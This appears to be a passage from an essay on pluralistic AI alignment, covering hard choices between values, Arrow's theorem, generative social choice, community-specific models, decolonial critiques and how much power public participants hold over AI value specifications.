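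People can't rank some other options even after careful thought. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Philosophers use a "small improvement test" to check whether two options are equal. If they are, any improvement to one makes it better. But the student could learn that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French and still not know what to do. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal either. Wang calls such options incommensurable, while Chang says that they may be "on a par". A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people can't tell which.

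This distinction exposes a gap in Spizzirri's argument. A utility function, the formula that an optimising system maximises, can exist as long as every pair of options is either ranked or tied. Berlin's point about units is compatible with that condition, but the choice facing Sartre's student violates it. The argument therefore applies to hard choices, not to every conflict between values.

Developers can rarely tell from their data how common hard choices are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare responses for alignment generally have to state a preference and can't answer that the two are incomparable. Even a "tie" button would mix hard choices with indifference. A researcher could separate them with the small improvement test, by making one response noticeably better and asking again. A rater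 who was indifferent will now choose the improved response, while one who faced a hard choice may still be unable to choose.

### Voting and Arrow's theorem

People can also combine their views by ranking options. This requires no unit of value, but it replaces the common scale with a common list, which somebody has to write before anyone votes. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose anything in between, even if most would have liked it.

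A shared list doesn't guarantee a consistent result. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies for medical disputes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the experts' conclusion | Show all the evidence | Report the critics |
| 2 | Show all the evidence | Report the critics | Give the experts' conclusion |
| 3 | Report the critics | Give the experts' conclusion | Show all the evidence |

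The majority's preferences form a cycle, because two-thirds prefer the experts' conclusion to all the evidence, two-thirds prefer the evidence to the critics, and two-thirds prefer the critics to the experts' conclusion.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

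- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No single person always decides the result.

The Borda count, which ordinary preference tuning resembles, produces a consistent ranking. But it breaks the second condition, because adding a third response can change which of the other two ranks higher.

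Arrow's theorem shows that giving up a unit of value limits how answers can be combined, but it doesn't prove that voting fails. Many real sets of rankings contain no circle, and a model that gives only one reply doesn't require a full group ranking, though related theorems limit rules that pick a single winner. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that finer scores from each person don't solve the problem on their own. Being able to compare people helps, for example by saying that Ben is less satisfied with a policy than Ana is. Arrow's result is therefore a reason for designers to bring back a scale that everyone shares.

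It also assumes that the voters and the options are already known. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, seem unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to add them up.

### Choosing a set of statements

In Fish and colleagues' generative social choice, people write their views freely, without a fixed list of options. A language model then writes a small set of statements to represent them, rather than a single winner. The model also predicts how each person would rate any statement, on seven levels from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

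The procedure assigns each of *n* people to one of *k* statements, with the same number of people per statement. It guarantees that no group of at least *n*/*k* people is ignored. A group is ignored if its members would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of.

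Suppose 12 people want three statements on medical disputes, so each statement should represent four people. Seven trust experts, four want to hear from critics, and one follows religious teaching.

| Round | People left | Statement | People it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | "Give the experts' conclusion" | Four who trust experts |
| 2 | 8 | "Tell me what the critics say" | The four who want critics |
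| 3 | 4 | A compromise | Three who trust experts and the religious person |

In each round, the model searches for the statement that any four of the remaining people would like most, judged by the least enthusiastic of the four. A simple count of supporters could have filled all three places with versions of the experts' view. The guarantee prevents that here because the four people who want critics are a large enough group to be entitled to a statement, but it doesn't protect the religious person. It is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts a group as represented if just one member is satisfied.

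To test the method, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion and had GPT-4o produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort but accepted legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the overall ratings. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements in one go, the figure was 78. The procedure therefore helped somewhat, but most of the success came from having five statements and a capable model. Five people would have rated a statement calling for a complete ban "exceptionally" and the one they were assigned lower, but they were too few to get such a statement because each one had to represent 20 people.

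The method needs no unit of value, because only the order of the seven rating levels matters. But combining the ratings does require a common scale, since "excellently" has to mean the same to everyone. If Ben never gives a rating above "very well", the procedure will treat him as lukewarm, serve more enthusiastic people first and probably leave him with the final compromise. The coding stage introduces another common scale. GPT-4o reduces each person's answers to bullet points, then scores how far every participant agrees with each of 50 points that the system picks at random. These scores help decide which people to group together when drafting statements, so a distinctive concern outside the 50 points may have little influence on the drafts.

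Later work addresses some of the technical limits. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for models that make mistakes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) draws statements from a fixed source instead of finding the best possible statement, which is the hardest step. This is much easier, but the source then determines what people can agree on. Fish and colleagues suggest a useful safeguard, which is to have participants vote on one another's original statements and to reject the model's set if any of those statements reveals an ignored group.

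A set of five statements is a good way to inform a legislature. But a developer who wants one chatbot still has to decide, in training, which statement the chatbot should follow and when.

### Separate models and published disagreement

Developers could instead let each community have its own model. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, gives the example of UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa. Jacaranda further trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on Kiswahili text and on questions about health, farming and other local topics. Newer training methods make such versions cheaper to produce because they adjust only a small set of added weights.

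Separate models remove the need to merge Kenyan and Canadian views of good medical advice. But someone still has to combine people's answers within each community, and Ana and Ben may live in the same house, so the problem of a common scale remains, though for fewer people. Gabriel adds that a local majority may support practices that oppress a minority, and that powerful AI may spread across borders as the internet did, so that communities can't keep their rules separate.

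Another option is to publish the disagreement without resolving it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging erases legitimate differences but that designers can, in principle, build methods that preserve them. For the food additive, a model's answer could include what regulators concluded, what the critics object to and why people trust one or the other. This works better for answering questions than for choosing actions. In content moderation, which is Spizzirri's example, values such as free expression and user safety conflict, and a post either stays up or comes down.

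Even reporting disagreement requires coding, because someone has to decide how many positions there are and which answers belong to each. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) observes that a model condensing many people's texts into one plays the same role as a formula for adding up votes.

The scale can also return in training if developers reward models for handling disagreement well. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes a score for whether a model revises its answers for good reasons or gives in to the user. It concedes that a score designed only by machine learning researchers and philosophers would favour their own standards of reasoning. A model that changed its answer in response to an Indigenous knowledge tradition could then lose points as if it had given in.

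### Looking for an option that is better on every value

London and Mohseni suggest that people can avoid some trade-offs by describing their options in more detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. After talking, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

The same could happen with the novel. "Blunt criticism" covers both a dismissive verdict and a detailed review that names every weakness and explains how to fix it. If the detailed review scored 8 for both honesty and kindness, it would at least match every other reply on honesty and beat them all on kindness. The model could then choose it without weighing honesty against kindness.

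London and Mohseni prove that such a search has some chance of success unless the person choosing is already certain that no such option exists. They don't show that the chance is large, and they accept that a search may only produce more options with the same conflict. For example, Sartre's student could think of many ways to help his mother from abroad without finding one as good as staying.

This approach needs no common unit, but the proof behind it gives each value its own numerical scale. People therefore have to agree on what the values are and what counts as more of each, and naming the values brings back a shared set of categories. If Ana scores a reply for honesty by whether it follows expert consensus and Ben scores it by whether it includes dissent, there may be no reply that both score as better. If the search finds no such reply, whoever combines the scores has to decide how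 much weight to give each.

Open answers are useful here because they often contain the details that make a better option possible. The PRISM participants who proposed replacing refusals with warnings did what the arborist and the baker did. Ratings on sliders for safety and freedom would not have revealed that solution.

### Decolonial critiques

All of these methods assume that people hold different views of a single world. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar rejects this assumption in *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018). A pluriverse is a world in which many worlds fit, an idea associated with the Zapatista movement in Mexico. If a community regards a river as an ancestor, then in Escobar's view a planner who asks people to score its environmental value has already made the mistake of treating a relative as a resource, whatever score they give. *Situated Bayes* (2025), which draws on Escobar,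 warns that software can produce "a seeming universalism" even when it uses Bayesian statistics, a method that starts from somebody's prior beliefs.

Drawing on anthropology, *Culture in the Code* (2026) proposes asking how values emerge in a society instead of which values AI should optimise. It also notes that anthropologists themselves have imposed outside categories on communities and mistaken one culture's logic for a universal one.

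Varshney applies decolonial thought to language models. *Coloniality* means forms of domination that outlast colonial rule, including treating Western knowledge as the default. Varshney finds it in three features of alignment. Companies that keep their models closed impose their own idea of right and wrong on everyone who builds on those models. They treat broad principles as universal, though the principles leave open the questions "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom? Honest in what way?" And they require explicit instructions, while many traditions teach morality through stories, dance and sculpture.

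As an alternative, Varshney draws on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu concept of right conduct that depends on a person's role, relationships and circumstances. A doctor can believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to prevent shock. No single ranking of truth and kindness could express this, because the right order changes with the situation. Varshney therefore asks for models that communities can adjust, values that come from the context of use, room for morality that isn't written as commands, and methods that communities can afford.

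The objection is strongest against scales that ignore context. A developer could record who is speaking to whom and learn different priorities for doctors and journalists, although someone would have to choose the roles. With a story, however, a developer would probably have to decide what it teaches before training on it.

Varshney is less convincing on harmful local values. The paper treats worries about too much relativism and the dangers of open models as paternalism to be dismantled. But it also reports that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism, and acknowledges criticism of the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Rejecting a company's universal rules doesn't settle who may speak for a community.

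### Who can change the categories

*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that its participants gave several meanings to the values in global AI ethics frameworks, though they did not reject them. It adds that a few institutions, regions and industries still decide how to define and enforce those values. On this view, the important question about a common scale is who controls it.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, separates outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. In outcome pluralism, a system produces varied answers or matches a population's views. In procedural pluralism, the people affected have authority over the categories, the evidence, the method of combining answers and later revisions. A model could describe a street from five perspectives, and all five descriptions could still rest on the assumption that a camera can see whether the street is "accessible".

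Mushkani calls the failure *ontological flattening* and says it occurs only when four conditions all hold: the original idea depends on context or is open to dispute; the system fixes it as a category, score or rule; disagreement disappears or is treated as noise; and the people affected have no real way to challenge the result. Using a category is therefore not a failure in itself. Simplifying is acceptable if its scope is limited, the reasons are recorded, dissent is preserved and people can seek changes.

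Mushkani applies this to three of his own projects on public space. In one, participants produced 634 concepts for good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as comfort and safety. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images, and the researchers used majority votes to train an image generator. People preferred its pictures to those of the untrained version more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer could mean indifference, a hard choice or a picture that didn't show enough, and these distinctions are lost when a model is trained only on winners and losers.

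In another study, 12 people rated 60 locations for inclusivity, and a model trained on their ratings scored about 45,000 street images. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, among other things, but the model could come to favour streets that look attractive in photographs. A city that used the resulting map to plan spending might repaint a street where people feel unwelcome for reasons other than its appearance.

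These cases illustrate the problem but don't show that procedural pluralism solves it. Mushkani chose them from his own work and presents the proposed audit as untested. In the audit, projects provide documents showing, for example, whether participants could object to a category and whether anyone had to reply, but they don't receive a score.

Giving participants authority over categories, such as the meaning of "inclusive", also doesn't remove the need to decide, because they will sometimes disagree about a revision and need a vote or a compromise. Mushkani accepts this and proposes "provisional consensus", in which institutions make a decision, give public reasons, record dissent and leave a way to reopen it. This also addresses one of Spizzirri's main concerns, which is more about freezing a specification of values than about making one. A common scale that people can change is less dangerous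 than a fixed one, even if both use the same formula.

### Participation without power

Critics of participatory AI add that consultation can be cosmetic. Mushkani summarises a line of work, going back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", that calls participation tokenistic when organisers consult people after making the main decisions. His own paper distinguishes several degrees of power:

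- Consultation lets people speak.
- Co-design lets them influence the categories.
- Delegated authority gives them a defined decision to make.
- A veto lets them stop a release under agreed conditions.
- A right of appeal obliges a named person to respond.

The best-known company projects rank low by this standard. Anthropic's researchers decided how many of the public's principles to keep, OpenAI's staff could reject any proposed change, and neither project gave participants a veto or a way to appeal. Open questions let participants describe problems in their own words but gave them no power to have those problems fixed.

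Calling all of this work "cosmetic" is still too strong. The public's principle on disability rights did reach Claude, and published data let outsiders check what the companies left out. Giving participants more power also has drawbacks. Mushkani warns that communities can tire of consultation, especially when organisers expect unpaid work. A small, unrepresentative panel with a veto could also block something that most people want, so the choice of participants matters more as their power grows.

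### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Gabriel has a reply to critics who say that no procedure can capture everyone's values. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, so developers who build one moral theory into AI, even a true one, would impose it on everyone else. The task is therefore to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, which makes alignment "political not metaphysical". Finding such principles doesn't require a common unit of value or a complete list of moral categories.

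Gabriel considers three routes. The first is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example, because some people defend them on religious grounds and others as a contract between citizens and the state. The second, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to work out what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. The third is to use voting and public discussion, which can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them.

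In an overlapping consensus, people can support the same rule for different reasons, so some hidden differences are harmless. Ana may want truthful AI because she respects science, while Ben wants it because he hates propaganda. But Ana and Ben also disagree about what the rule requires the AI to do. Gabriel raises this problem, asking whether agreement on terms such as "fairness" is genuine or whether the words are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. A fair procedure can therefore do without a shared justification, but people must understand the rule similarly enough to know what they are approving. Follow-up questions and test cases can check this before a vote.

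Spizzirri objects that people also disagree about which procedure is fair, so choosing one doesn't avoid the problem. Gabriel concedes that a vote on how to vote could run into the same paradoxes, and doesn't expect any system to be perfect. But the objection applies equally to elections and courts, which people often accept without agreeing on a theory of justice. It would defeat a claim to have found the correct values, whereas Gabriel claims only that people can have good reason to accept a result they disagree with.

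Critics who would rather not combine answers at all also have to say what should happen instead. Varshney's own account shows that the provider's values apply by default when a model is closed. If Ben's community refuses to vote because he can't express what he means by truth on the ballot, the model will still answer questions about additives based on the developer's view of whom to trust. Refusing makes most sense when a vote would change nothing and the company would use it to claim public support.

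Gabriel's account also suggests a way to tell a fair procedure from a cosmetic one. An overlapping consensus has to be stable, meaning people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Neither the Anthropic experiment nor OpenAI's exercise had participants judge the resulting model after using it. A developer could ask Ana and Ben, after a month with the model, whether it is truthful in the sense they voted for. If Ben says no, his answer records the difference that the vote concealed, and whoever maintains the rules would owe him a response.
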